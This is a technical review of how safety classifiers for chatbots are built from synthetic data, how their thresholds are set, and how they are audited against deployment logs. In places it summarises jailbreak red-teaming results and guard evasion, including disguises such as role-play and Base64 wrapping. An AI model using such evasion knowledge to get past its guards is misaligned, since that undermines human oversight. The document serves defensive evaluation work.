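Many tests are too small to support the rates they report. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.42 percent, based on one flag in 238 harmless items, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2 percent, nearly five times the reported figure. WildGuardTest has roughly 900 harmless prompts, so even if a guard flagged none of them, the result would show only that its false-positive rate is probably below about 0.33 percent.

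The bound also applies only to the kind of item tested. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard that blocks unauthorised requests to web applications, reports no blocks in 1,732 harmless requests produced by a traffic generator, and an upper bound of 0.22 percent on the rate of wrongly blocked requests. (The simple formula gives 0.17 percent; the published figure matches a slightly more cautious one.) The developers also ran a small test with a real browser, which reached parts of the applications that their synthetic data had missed. Generating more requests the same way would have lowered the bound without covering those parts.

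The items must also be independent. Near-copies of the same prompt are not, and neither are 3,000 messages from a handful of users.

Harmless examples are easy to collect once a product has traffic. When harmful requests are rare, a guard's false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of all messages it flags, because that share includes the false positives. If a guard flags 0.2 percent of a random sample, the developer knows before anyone labels the messages that the false-positive rate is at most about 0.2 percent, give or take sampling error. Reading the flagged messages then shows how many flags were wrong.

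### Resetting the threshold on traffic

A threshold that produces a 1 percent false-positive rate on synthetic data will produce a different rate on real traffic if the classifier scores ordinary messages differently. PGuard's developers set its thresholds on a held-out validation set. At those thresholds, its six versions flagged 0.2 to 0.6 percent of Alpaca prompts and 7.0 to 9.6 percent of WildChat prompts.

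The meaning of a classifier's score depends on the base rate of harmful messages. Suppose a classifier is trained on balanced data, and 90 percent of the messages in that data that it scores at 0.9 are harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or about a 0.9 percent chance that the message is harmful. The default threshold of 0.5 therefore no longer marks the point above which a message is more likely to be harmful than not.

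Thresholds don't carry over well between classifiers either. PGuard has a separate threshold for each category of harm. The threshold for prompts about gaining unauthorised access to accounts or systems ranged from 10 to 87 percent across 12 versions of the guard trained with the same recipe.

To reset a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a developer could score 20,000 recent messages, have someone read the highest-scoring ones and remove any that are harmful, and then choose the threshold that 20 of the remaining messages exceed. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the sample would contain about 20 harmful messages. If those had the 20 highest scores and nobody removed them, the developer would set the threshold too high and miss harmful messages with slightly lower scores.

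Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show how much the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can change even when the prompts stay the same. They studied linear classifiers that read a language model's activations, set each threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate, and then replaced the language model with an updated version. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, because harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones even though the scores of both had moved. A developer who monitored only AUC would therefore have missed the change in false positives.

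In the nine comparisons from the first part of their study, resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without new labels. They also describe a concurrent study in which resetting worked only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold. Resetting the threshold on model-written prompts is therefore risky. Real traffic can be used to correct the false-positive rate, but it contains too few harmful messages to show easily how the new threshold affects recall. The section on deployment logs discusses this problem.

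## Can training on synthetic data carry over to real users?

Training on synthetic data can carry over to real users, at least for some tasks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic trained largely on synthetic data and then ran on live traffic for a month, flagging 0.05 percent of queries. Few other developers have published tests on their own traffic. Most of those developers also used real data at another stage, such as training or setting thresholds, so their results show how well synthetic data works when combined with real data.

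### OpenAI's moderation system

Markov and colleagues built OpenAI's moderation classifier in 2022, when GPT-3 was the best generator they had. They found few public examples of self-harm or graphic violence, so they used GPT-3 to generate the first ones from templates. One self-harm template specified the narrator, the time of the event and the kind of text, required the word "camera", banned the phrase "self-harm", and asked for average writing with some errors. For categories that stayed rare in traffic, the team prompted GPT-3 with existing harmful examples to generate more, then sent the results to annotators.

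They also used synthetic data to correct a bias. Early versions of the classifier confidently labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful, so they filled sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless.

They scored three versions of the classifier on texts from OpenAI's traffic to see what each kind of data added. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the base rate.

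| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 labelled from traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
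| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The synthetic examples improved seven of the eight categories and made graphic violence worse. The real examples then raised the average by more than three times as much. Markov and colleagues credit the template sentences for the gain on hate, so the 69,000 synthetic examples were probably mostly template sentences. That would explain why self-harm hardly improved. They say that synthetic examples for rare categories also helped noticeably, but give no figures. They did not test the real examples without the synthetic ones, so the table can't show whether synthetic data still helps once a team has plenty of labelled traffic.

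Production traffic helped even without labels. In a second set of runs, the team added 100,000 unlabelled production texts and trained the classifier so that a second component could not distinguish its representations of these texts from those of the labelled training text. With only the public labels, this raised the average from 0.38 to 0.53, more than the synthetic examples had achieved. Adding the synthetic examples as well left the average at 0.53. Fomin gained only 0.4 points from a similar method, but his training data included nothing from the source used for testing.

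Mixing in large amounts of carelessly labelled synthetic text made the classifier worse. The team generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained and took each label from the instruction or from the examples in the prompt. They suspect that the wrong labels interfered with the training of a classifier that already had good data.

Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from templates. One version of the classifier flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. Those examples came from a hand-written test suite, but a generator working from templates could easily produce the same imbalance. To find such phrases, the team deleted words from training texts until the classifier's score dropped below 0.8, which cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97 percent of the key words they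 found this way were unsafe. The rest included punctuation marks and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorised.

The main correction was active learning, in which the classifier helps choose what people label next. In each round of the team's experiment, the current classifier scored 500,000 texts from traffic. People then labelled about 2,000 of them, including some chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40 percent of the texts chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample. After three rounds, this method had improved the classifier's performance in every category more than random sampling had. Active learning needs an initial classifier that can recognise some harmful text, and synthetic data can be used to train one when no public examples exist.

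### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took on a narrower task, stopping a chatbot from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started from a constitution, a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons lists ordinary chemistry and gardening advice as harmless. It also lists crimes unrelated to chemistry as harmless, such as running a Ponzi scheme, because this classifier was meant to catch only chemical weapons content.

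A model without safety training wrote requests for each category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The pipeline translated and paraphrased the results and wrapped some of them in known jailbreaks. The team also added harmless text from contractors but included no production traffic.

The prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai. The training data was not the only cause, because Anthropic had deliberately favoured robustness in the design and thresholds. To lower the rate, the team greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, generated more data with more varied wording, and reset the thresholds. The table shows how often this and later versions refused real traffic.

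| System | Target | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | All four kinds of weapon | 44% |
| 2025, improved | All four kinds of weapon | 1.74% |
| 2025, improved | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without it |
| 2026, earlier design rebuilt | All four kinds of weapon | 0.073% |
| 2026, reads prompt and reply together | All four kinds of weapon | 0.038% |
| 2026, two stages | All four kinds of weapon | 0.036% |
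| 2026, production version | All four kinds of weapon | 0.050% |

The 0.38 points come from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so they represent about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare this 2025 figure with their own 0.05 percent from 2026, but the 2025 figure counts conversations, the 2026 figure counts queries, and the two classifiers had different targets. It is fairer to compare the 0.05 percent with the 0.073 percent from their rebuilt version of the earlier design. Two other 2026 designs refused less traffic than the production version, but Anthropic preferred the production version because it took far less compute to run and was harder to get past.

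Real conversations also helped set the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tuned theirs partly on WildChat, a public collection of such conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two 2026 systems to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, and the systems then refused 0.073 and 0.038 percent of Anthropic's traffic. The rate on WildChat therefore overestimated the rate on Anthropic's traffic, but by less than a factor of three.

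Sharma and colleagues tested how much the synthetic harmless examples mattered by training classifiers without them while keeping the fixed pool of other harmless text. Robustness to jailbreaks was more than 40 percent higher with the synthetic examples. Sharma and colleagues think the examples help the classifier recognise the harmless queries used to set the thresholds. Without the examples, the classifier could also have learned to associate the generator's style with harm, because nearly all the text from the generator was harmful. The team set the thresholds partly on OR-Bench's model-written harmless prompts. If the classifier gave those prompts high scores because of their style, the team would have had to raise the threshold and let more attacks through.

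A low average refusal rate can hide much higher rates for some users. Sharma and colleagues selected 1,000 harmless WildChat conversations about chemistry. The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4 percent that the chatbot would have answered, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. The classifiers also flagged 26 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but only 1.5 percent of those in the easier MMLU. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors.

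Traffic data can't show how many harmful requests got through, because nobody labelled the requests the classifiers passed. Anthropic therefore paid people to attack the system. In 2025 they attacked the prototype that refused 44 percent of traffic, so their lack of success is weak evidence about a usable product. The 2026 test is more convincing because the testers attacked the same production system that flagged 0.05 percent of traffic. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

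So the training carried over to harmful requests that people wrote, although paid attackers are not typical users. The harmful training data may not have been purely synthetic, however. For one offline test, Cunningham and colleagues included only testers whose exchanges had never been used in training, which suggests that other testers' exchanges had been. They also say that training data closer to production traffic might improve the classifiers further.

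### Fence's tests on bank users' queries

*Fence* is a method for building a guard for one application when a company has almost no examples of misuse. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tried it on two systems at JPMorgan Chase. One guard screened for prompt injection in a search engine for financial reports, and the other for off-topic questions to a cash-management chatbot.

The method borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fakes and another learns to detect them. A generator writes unsafe queries in the style of the application. A second model, the discriminator, is given one real and one synthetic query, picks the synthetic one and explains the choice. A third model rewrites the generator's instructions to avoid the features that identified the query as synthetic. When further changes stop helping, the generator uses the final instructions to write the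 training data.

All the harmful training examples were synthetic, and all the harmless ones came from user queries. The test sets contained only real queries labelled by people. The prompt injection set had 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries, and the off-topic set had 154 safe and 46 unsafe. Macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries.

| Guard | Prompt injection, macro F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic, macro F1 | Accuracy |
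|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained with Fence | 0.92 | 95% | 0.66 | 76% |
| Trained on data from a single generation pass | 0.86 | 92% | 0.45 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.73 | 78% | 0.45 | 72% |
| Gemma-3-1B, not trained | 0.45 | 80% | 0.44 | 77% |

The prompt-injection result is strong evidence that training on synthetic attacks can carry over to real ones. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 500 synthetic attacks and 500 real harmless queries beat a much larger prompted model. Rewriting the instructions repeatedly added 6 points of macro F1 over a single pass.

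The off-topic guard was much less useful. The untrained model scored the same as a classifier that flags nothing, and Fence's accuracy was a point lower. The trained guard improved on the alternatives. However, the published scores imply that it caught roughly 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 others, so about half of its flags would have been wrong.

Both guards could learn to flag synthetic style instead of harm, because every training query in that style was harmful. A guard that relied on this shortcut would miss real misuse, which has no such style. That may be one reason the off-topic guard missed so much, though the topic boundary could also be hard to learn from 250 examples. Lakara and colleagues had the same problem within the pipeline. When they let the discriminator's own instructions evolve, it began detecting harmful content instead of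 synthetic text, since the two always occurred together. They solved this by keeping its instructions fixed. Adding synthetic harmless queries to the training set, as Anthropic did, might have removed the shortcut for the guards too.

### Detectors of personal information and high-stakes conversations

Probes are among the cheapest classifiers. Like Fomin's classifiers, they read a language model's activations. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire built probes to find personal information in text handled by AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer. Goodfire reports in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* that probes that read features from a sparse autoencoder carried over from synthetic training data to real production data much better than other probes. The sparse autoencoder probes performed about as well as prompted language models, and Goodfire estimates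 that they cost 15 to 500 times less to run.

This is a developer's account of its own product. Personal information is also easier to define than harm. A phone number, for example, counts as personal information whether a model or a customer typed it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got the opposite result when detecting harmful intent in jailbreaks. Probes that used a few sparse-autoencoder features did distinctly worse on new kinds of jailbreak than plain linear probes, which were nearly perfect. Which kind of probe works better therefore seems to depend on the task.

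*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested probes meant to find conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences. The researchers trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for synthetic conversations and tested them on several other datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55 percent for the best language-model baseline. The training clearly carried over in part, but the probe still missed more than half of the cases. It could be acceptable as a low-compute first filter at a higher false-positive rate, with a slower model checking whatever it flags.

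### BARRED's debates about labels

Synthetic data can also fail to carry over because its labels are wrong. Mazza and Levi addressed this in BARRED, their method for training a guard on a single company rule. GPT-5-mini first lists how cases under the rule can vary, then writes difficult examples, each with an intended label. One copy of the model defends that label whatever the objections, while two other copies judge it over at most two rounds. The example enters the training set only if both judges accept the label. Otherwise the generator uses their objections to rewrite the example, and discards it after too many failures.

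One example was meant to follow a rule about users who repeat the same message three times. The user asked whether adding legs to a bet raised the payout, whether adding them lowered it, and whether removing them lowered it. One judge labeled these as rewordings of the same question, so the generator replaced one with an unrelated question about cashing out.

Mazza and Levi made 1,000 training examples for each of four tasks. Each cell below shows percent accuracy on a human-curated test, then on a synthetic test that a person checked.

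| Model | Repeated messages | Employee privacy | Research plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52 / 60 | 70 / 85 | 52 / 53 | 80 / 91 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained with BARRED | 96 / 93 | 87 / 98 | 93 / 98 | 89 / 99 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 94 / 90 | 87 / 98 | 92 / 93 | 73 / 94 |

Training raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on the human-curated tests by 9 to 44 points. On health advice, the trained model did much better than GPT-5-mini, which had generated and labelled its training data. On the other three tasks, the two models were within 2 points of each other, and tests of 112 to 164 items are too small to show which was better. The practical benefit on those tasks is being able to use a smaller model.

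The synthetic tests were easier on three of the four tasks, especially health advice. GPT-5-mini, which was not trained on BARRED's data, scored 21 points lower on the human-curated version of the health test than on the synthetic one. The gap therefore can't come only from training a classifier on patterns in the generator's output. A company with only the synthetic test would have expected its health guard to misclassify 1 percent of cases, but it misclassified 11 percent on the human-curated test.

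In an ablation, training on examples produced with a debate procedure gave 85 percent accuracy on a human-curated test. Training on unverified examples gave 58 percent, and having a single model criticise and revise its own examples gave 53 percent. The debate procedure both filters and rewrites examples, and the unverified examples had neither step, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from correct labels.

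None of the tests used traffic from a deployed product. For research plans, an annotator inserted errors into model-written plans. For the two dialogue rules, the researchers added their own annotated dialogues to a small public set. The results show that the training carried over to examples people chose or edited. This is weaker evidence than Fence's test on real queries.

### How HaloGuard's pipeline tries to imitate real prompts

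*HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that model-written prompts tend to be too clean and uniform, which inflates accuracy and leaves a gap with real traffic. Its pipeline uses several methods to remove the generator's habits from the training data, and is the most elaborate attempt to do so.

The generator receives an existing prompt and copies its length, tone and vocabulary while writing about an assigned topic. It produces a harmful prompt and a harmless twin in the same call, so both have the same style. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with one about how investigators recognise arson. The source data contains about 156,000 twins, which follow nine fixed approaches, including legal, historical and journalistic ones.

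The developers also apply the same disguises to both classes, as Han and colleagues did with jailbreak tactics. The disguises include role-play, claims of authority, Base64 encoding, and formats such as JSON and tables. In the source data, a model wrote the disguises for about 74,000 records, and a program applied them to 210,000.

Generated prompts tend to come out longer than requested, so the pipeline sets a lower length in its requests and keeps short, fragmentary prompts from being expanded. A later step rewrites some of the prompts to sound more like a person wrote them.

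These steps target known weaknesses but could introduce new ones. The harmless twins are written from the perspective of a defender or scholar and refer to real laws, cases or agencies. A classifier could learn to treat such references as a sign that a prompt is safe, and an attacker could then add them to a harmful prompt. Including harmful prompts with educational pretexts should reduce this risk. The main text reports no experiment that removes the anchors, twins, disguises or length control one at a time, so it is unclear which of them help.

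The style anchors are also less realistic than they sound. The developers list about 161,000 external prompts as anchors or difficult training examples. Nearly a third come from WildGuard's data, in which models wrote 87 percent of the prompts. Only about 10,700, or 7 percent, come from ToxicChat and WildChat, the two listed collections of real chatbot messages. The developers attribute another 21,000 to XSTest, which has only 450 prompts, so most must be variants.

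### Whether HaloGuard's scores show transfer

More than half of the 161,000 prompts come from the training sets of WildGuard, ToxicChat and the two versions of Aegis, four benchmarks that the developers also use to test HaloGuard. They kept the test sets out, but HaloGuard, like GuardReasoner on ToxicChat, is still tested on data from sources it has already seen.

The smaller HaloGuard has an F1 of 83.5 on ToxicChat. LR-GUARD's F1 was almost exactly the same when Islam and colleagues trained it on ToxicChat, and 14 points lower than HaloGuard's when they trained it on WildGuardMix. HaloGuard may have reached this score with only a small number of ToxicChat prompts, which would be useful to know for a company with a few thousand logged messages.

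HaloGuard's score of 95.9 on WildGuardTest is harder to explain. Most other recent guards score about 89, and the annotators' disagreements imply enough label errors that even a perfect classifier might score only around 95. Later rechecking may have removed some of those errors. If it didn't, HaloGuard may have learned some of the patterns in the dataset's labelling from the related training prompts.

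The best evidence of transfer in the benchmark results comes from the set OpenAI released in 2022, which is not among the listed sources. The two HaloGuard models score 83.7 and 87.4 on it, while the best of the eight other guard models scores 81.0. This suggests that the training carried over to an unfamiliar source. But the set consists of web pages and model-generated text, so it doesn't test the models on what people type to a chatbot.

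Much of PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages, is translated from WildGuardMix, the largest source of anchors for HaloGuard's data. HaloGuard's developers nevertheless describe the test as out of distribution because, they say, it shares no English source with their data. The smaller HaloGuard model scores 86.1 on it and the larger one 88.0, compared with 87.1 for the best competing guard.

To balance the data, the developers included both harmful and harmless prompts in every language, but the smaller guard still flagged harmless prompts far more often in some languages than in others. It flagged 68.5 percent of them in Indian languages and 62.7 percent in Southeast Asian ones, compared with about 22 percent in English and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in the two worst groups. Their own figures don't support this, because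 harmful prompts made up 29 to 30 percent of the data for those groups and only 25 percent for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Translation quality or the choice of harmless examples could be responsible instead.

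## How can a synthetic test set be checked against deployment logs?

A developer can compare a synthetic test set with deployment logs without labeling the prompts, but this shows only where the two sets differ. To estimate how many harmful prompts the classifier misses, people have to read and label a sample of the logs.

### Why the check needs real data

*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) argues that synthetic data cannot be used to establish its own validity. The paper studies tables of numbers, such as medical records, in which one class is rare. Researchers often enlarge the rare class with invented examples, which a program places between pairs of real ones in that class. The usual check finds the real example closest to each invented one, and passes the invented one if that neighbour belongs to the rare class. But the neighbour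 is often one of the original pair, so nearly all the invented examples pass.

They corrected the check by splitting the real data in half, generating examples from one half and looking for neighbours in the other. On three medical datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of 91 generation methods passed the usual check, and none passed the corrected one. A method from their own group had the usual check built in, so all its examples passed, but up to 88 percent of them failed the corrected check. Realistic examples can fail too. Depending on the dataset, 18 to 84 percent of real rare-class examples did, because they lay in regions where the common class was more likely.

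Hassanat and colleagues also prove a worst-case result for a generator that produces examples only from one region, which contains a share ε of real cases. If the developer has n real examples, the chance that any of them comes from that region is at most nε. With 1,000 real examples and a region that contains one in 10,000 real cases, the chance is at most 10 percent. If none comes from the region, the developer's data look the same whether the labels on the generated examples are all right or all wrong, so the developer cannot use any statistic calculated from those data to tell which is true.

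Hassanat and colleagues limit their claims to tabular data with two classes, and only part of their argument extends to text. A person can read a synthetic prompt and judge it under the label policy without seeing any real traffic, which is rarely possible with a row of numbers. The argument applies better to the claim that synthetic prompts resemble a product's traffic, because two products with very different users could use the same test set, and no one could tell from the set alone which product's traffic it resembled.

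The usual check has a similar flaw when applied to text. HaloGuard's generator copies the style of existing prompts, so comparing its output with those same prompts would make the output look more realistic than it is. A developer who gives a generator logged prompts as examples should set aside other logged prompts for the audit.

### The claim and the sample

An audit starts with a written statement of what the test score is supposed to show, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend. Synthetic data can suit one use but not another. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026), four language models answered a survey about AI as if they were particular respondents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 best matched individual people's answers, but other models sometimes better matched the spread of answers across the whole sample.

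A claim specific enough to check might be that the guard catches at least 85 percent of the English prompts sent in October that violate version 3 of the policy. The policy version and period are needed because both rules and traffic change. The claim should also specify what to count, since one user's script can send the same prompt 10,000 times. Pinterest faces a similar choice when it measures how much harmful content its users see. It counts views instead of posts, because a post may get many views or none (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

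The developer then draws a random sample from all the traffic the claim covers. User reports can't replace this sample. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that went to harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

Privacy rules limit what anyone can sample and read. OpenAI masked personal details in logged text before using it for its moderation classifier, and Pinterest restricts access to its samples and limits how long it keeps them. Contracts may also exclude some customers' logs. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude, but the published results leave out all business customers (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An audit with the same exclusion would provide no evidence about how a guard performs for businesses.

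An earlier filter may also have kept some harmful prompts out of the logs. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful prompts, the old filter blocks 800, and the log keeps only the other 200. A new classifier that catches 150 of those 200 appears to have a recall of 75 percent. If it would also have caught 760 of the 800 blocked prompts, its recall on everything users sent is 91 percent. The old filter would have a recall of zero on the same log, so the log can't be used to compare the two.

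The developer can avoid most of this problem by logging every prompt before the filter acts. Classifiers that screen replies are harder to audit, because a blocked prompt never gets a reply, but the developer could generate the missing replies offline with the same chatbot. Logging can't recover what people would have sent without the filter, because some users reword a blocked request, others leave, and the operator bans a few.

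### Telling synthetic prompts from logged ones

Next, the developer trains a small source detector, separate from the safety classifier, to tell synthetic prompts from logged ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the method. The developer mixes equal numbers of prompts from both sources, trains the detector on part of the mixture, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two sources have the same distribution, accuracy on n held-out prompts should be about 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 / (2√n).

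With 1,000 held-out prompts, the detector's accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points if it were guessing, and it would exceed 52.6 percent one time in 20. If its true accuracy were 55 percent, the test would distinguish it from guessing 94 percent of the time with 1,000 prompts and about 41 percent of the time with 200.

The developer should run the test separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Otherwise, the detector can use the difference between the share of harmful prompts in the test set and in the logs. If 46 percent of the test set and 1 percent of the logs are harmful, a detector that relied only on whether each prompt was harmful would have an AUC of 0.725, even if the prompts were otherwise alike.

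The harmless prompts in a synthetic test set are easy to check against deployment logs, because almost any random sample of traffic will do. Harmful prompts are scarce in the logs, and the ones a developer has already identified are mostly those that the guard flagged. Comparing synthetic prompts with these would leave out the harmful prompts that the guard misses, so the check on harmful prompts should wait until people have labelled a wider sample of traffic.

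An AUC near 0.5 means this detector can't distinguish the synthetic examples from the logged ones, though a better one might. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that simple classifiers miss complicated patterns, while flexible ones need more of the data for training and leave less for testing.

A high AUC is common and can have trivial causes, such as trailing spaces or the names of recent products. The developer can remove obvious giveaways, retrain the detector, and read the prompts it classifies most confidently. The developer can then check whether the guard makes more mistakes on the synthetic prompts that look most like logged ones than on those that look least like them. If it does, the test set probably overstates the guard's accuracy. Equal error rates are reassuring only about the kinds of prompt in the test set.

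### Finding topics that the test set leaves out

A detector's AUC doesn't show which prompts are missing. To find them, the developer can combine both sets, group similar prompts into clusters, and count how many prompts in each cluster come from each source. The results might look like this invented example, with a test set of 2,000 prompts:

| Cluster | Share of logged prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
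| Editing résumés | 6% | 0 |
| Fantasy role-play | 4% | 3 |
| Questions about medicines | 2% | 140 |
| Writing malware | 0.01% | 210 |

This test set could not show that a guard wrongly flags résumés. Anthropic's classifiers had this fault, which Tamkin and colleagues found by using Clio on a random sample of conversations with Claude.

Clio has a language model summarise each conversation, leaving out private details. A program then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title for each group. In most uses, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, so that nobody can identify the people in them. Safety investigations skip that step and can link results to accounts, but only a few authorised staff see the results. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. In one test, Clio recovered the topics of 19,476 conversations with 94 percent accuracy, although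 those conversations were synthetic.

To check the safety classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. The average rating in each cluster had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged. The clusters where the two measures differed were the most useful for finding errors. Besides résumés, the classifiers wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60 percent of conversations in a cluster about writing extreme sexual and violent fiction, and 31 percent in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

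Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct, so the comparison misses any errors the model and the classifiers share. The two low flag rates equal recall only if every conversation in those clusters broke the rules. The clusters are good places to look for errors, but people have to read some of the conversations to confirm the errors.

Clio also found abuse that a test made of separate prompts can't represent. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam.

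Coverage depends on the size of the clusters. Nearly every cluster will contain some test prompts if there are 20 large ones, but most will contain none if there are 20,000 small ones. Clusters without test prompts may not matter if the guard handles the logged prompts in them well. The developer can start with those that have the most traffic or an unusually high flag rate. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent and will miss a single case of extreme misuse.

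### Reweighting the test set

If the test set contains every kind of prompt but in the wrong proportions, the developer can give each test item a weight:

w(x) = p_log(x) / p_syn(x)

Here p_log(x) and p_syn(x) are the probabilities of prompt x in the logs and in the synthetic set. Nobody knows these probabilities, but the source detector can estimate their ratio. If the detector was trained on equal numbers of prompts from both sources and gives a test prompt probability d of coming from the logs, that prompt's weight is roughly d / (1 − d). The reweighted error rate is the sum of the weights of the items the guard gets wrong, divided by the sum of all the weights.

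Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test prompts are of a kind rare in the logs, with a weight of 0.2 each, and the other 100 are of a kind common in the logs, with a weight of 8.2 each. The guard misclassifies 2 percent of the 900 and 12 percent of the 100. Its error rate is 3 percent before reweighting and 10.2 percent after.

The higher figure relies mostly on 100 items, so it is less precise than the size of the test set suggests. The effective sample size measures this loss:

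effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size for these weights is 1,000² / 6,760, or about 148, so the reweighted rate is about as precise as one from 148 random logged prompts. If the detector separates the sources almost perfectly, a few test items will carry nearly all the weight and the effective sample size will be tiny.

Reweighting can't help where the test set has no examples, because p_syn(x) is zero there and no item can be given the weight. If 30 percent of the traffic in this example were of kinds that the test set lacks, the rate of 10.2 percent would describe only the other 70 percent, and the overall error rate could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent. The gap would not show up in the effective sample size, because that is calculated only from items in the test set.

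Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that even when the synthetic data covers every kind of logged prompt, an accurate estimate in many settings needs about e^D items, where D is the average of log w(x) over logged prompts. D is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the required sample is about 150 items when D is 5 and 22,000 when D is 10. They also warn against relying on the variance calculated from the sample, because it will be misleadingly low if the sample happens to lack the items with the largest weights.

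*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared reweighted estimates of how often language models fail with direct counts. When the sample covered nearly all the kinds of failure, a reweighted estimate was the most accurate for every target. When coverage was poor, the reweighted estimates were far too low, or far too high if the sample happened to include one rare failure that received a huge weight. The paper measured coverage using failures it had already counted, and an auditor would not have those counts.

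Reweighting also doesn't correct labels that follow a different policy from the product's.

### Estimating recall

The most direct check is to have people label logged prompts. In a purely random sample, they would mostly be labeling harmless messages, so the developer can sample flagged and unflagged prompts separately.

Suppose a guard flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 logged prompts. Annotators label 500 of the flagged prompts and 5,000 of the others.

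| | Prompts | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 150 (30%) | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 5 (0.1%) | 990 |

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the formula for this design, which lawyers use to check searches through large document collections. With N₁ flagged prompts and N₀ others, and p₁ and p₀ as the shares of each sample that are harmful,

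recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

In this example, recall is 3,000 / 3,990, or about 75 percent.

The recall estimate depends heavily on the five harmful prompts in the unflagged sample, because each one represents 198 in the traffic. If annotators had found four, the estimate would be 79 percent, and with six it would be 72 percent. Counts this small vary a lot by chance. A count of five is compatible with an expected number from about 1.6 to 11.7, or 320 to 2,310 missed prompts in the traffic. Counting only this source of error, the 95 percent range for recall is roughly 56 to 90 percent. The flagged sample adds little uncertainty, since its 30 percent is accurate to about 4 points either way.

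A guard that met a target of 85 percent could easily produce this result, and so could one that missed nearly half of the harmful prompts. The developer would have to label many more unflagged prompts to tell them apart.

Webber warns that a small sample may contain no missed items, which would make recall look perfect. If annotators had read only 500 unflagged prompts, they would have had a 61 percent chance of finding no harmful ones. Estimated recall would then have been 100 percent, even though true recall could have been as low as about 34 percent. A team that reports only the estimate therefore has an incentive to label fewer prompts.

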